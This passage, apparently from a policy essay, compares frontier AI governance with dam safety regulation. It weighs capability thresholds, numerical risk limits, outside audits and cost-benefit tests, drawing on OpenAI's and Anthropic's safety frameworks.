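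OpenAI imposed the September order on itself. The Corps and Reclamation also give themselves orders, but they are public agencies and don't lose customers to competitors when they lower a reservoir. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes OpenAI's complaint that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

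Competition also makes a developer's own limits unstable. In 2025, Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk "below acceptable levels". Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't promise to follow alone. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on. The dam agencies have also loosened their guidelines, as the Corps did with its exceptions in 2022, but not to keep up with competitors.

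FERC is a better model for AI than the Corps or Reclamation because it regulates dams that belong to others. Touzet and colleagues propose a roughly similar arrangement, in which developers would have to model the risk of their systems, independent experts would audit the results, and a regulator would compare them with preset limits before certifying a system for release. They leave the choice of limits to policymakers.

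They also looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that each combines probability estimates with fixed requirements. Reclamation does the same when it forbids designers to use a low risk estimate as a reason to leave out a standard filter. AI could have similar rules. For example, OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access, and an inspector wouldn't need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe to check whether a developer does this.

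Some of what dam-style limits would require already exists. OpenAI has given four outside organizations access to its internal models and systems, and ITPro reports that they will publish findings. Companies' frameworks have also become a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. But evaluators have much less power if they can only publish reports than a regulator that can refuse permission.

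OpenAI's leaders have also proposed shared limits on capability, and want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass one. The limits would depend partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist admits that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

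### False precision and hidden judgements

Sceptics of numerical limits worry that a figure like 1 in 100,000 would look like knowledge when it was mostly opinion. The Bureau of Reclamation's staff had far better data than AI developers have, yet they trusted error bands because they came from a spreadsheet. A developer with billions of dollars at stake also has a reason to report a low number. It could slightly underestimate the probability of each step in a chain of events, and because those probabilities are multiplied together, the final figure could be far too low without any single estimate looking unreasonable.

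However, a developer that uses capability thresholds makes the same judgement without writing it down. Suppose that 100 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, and that a model just below the threshold would double that chance. Releasing the model adds about a 1 percent chance each year of a successful attack. If the developer calls the model acceptable because it hasn't reached the threshold, it has accepted that added risk, even if nobody calculated it. Touzet and colleagues make the general point that capabilities are "sources of risks, not risks themselves".

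Capability thresholds also leave companies with an incentive to cheat, because testing a model less thoroughly can keep its measured capabilities below a threshold. This is one reason the EU Code calls for a safety margin. With a published risk estimate, outsiders can at least see which step of the estimate they disagree with.

The reply makes a convincing case for making developers publish their estimates, with ranges and assumptions, but it doesn't show that the estimates would be accurate enough to decide whether a model passes. Estimates that accurate seem realistic for common cybercrime, where regulators could compare predictions with actual losses. For extinction, a regulator would learn little from an estimate of 1 in 2 million, and would do better to rely on fixed requirements and the power to stop a training run.

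The "as low as reasonably practicable" test may also be easier to use than a limit, because developers know what their safeguards cost. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If the computing it covers cost $10 billion a year, the monitoring would cost $2 billion. At $13 million per death, it would break even by preventing about 154 expected deaths a year, which it could do by lowering the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in 50 million. A regulator could reasonably require the monitoring without knowing whether the total risk was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. But almost any safeguard that might slightly reduce the chance of extinction would pass the same test, so the regulator would still need another way to decide when a developer had done enough.
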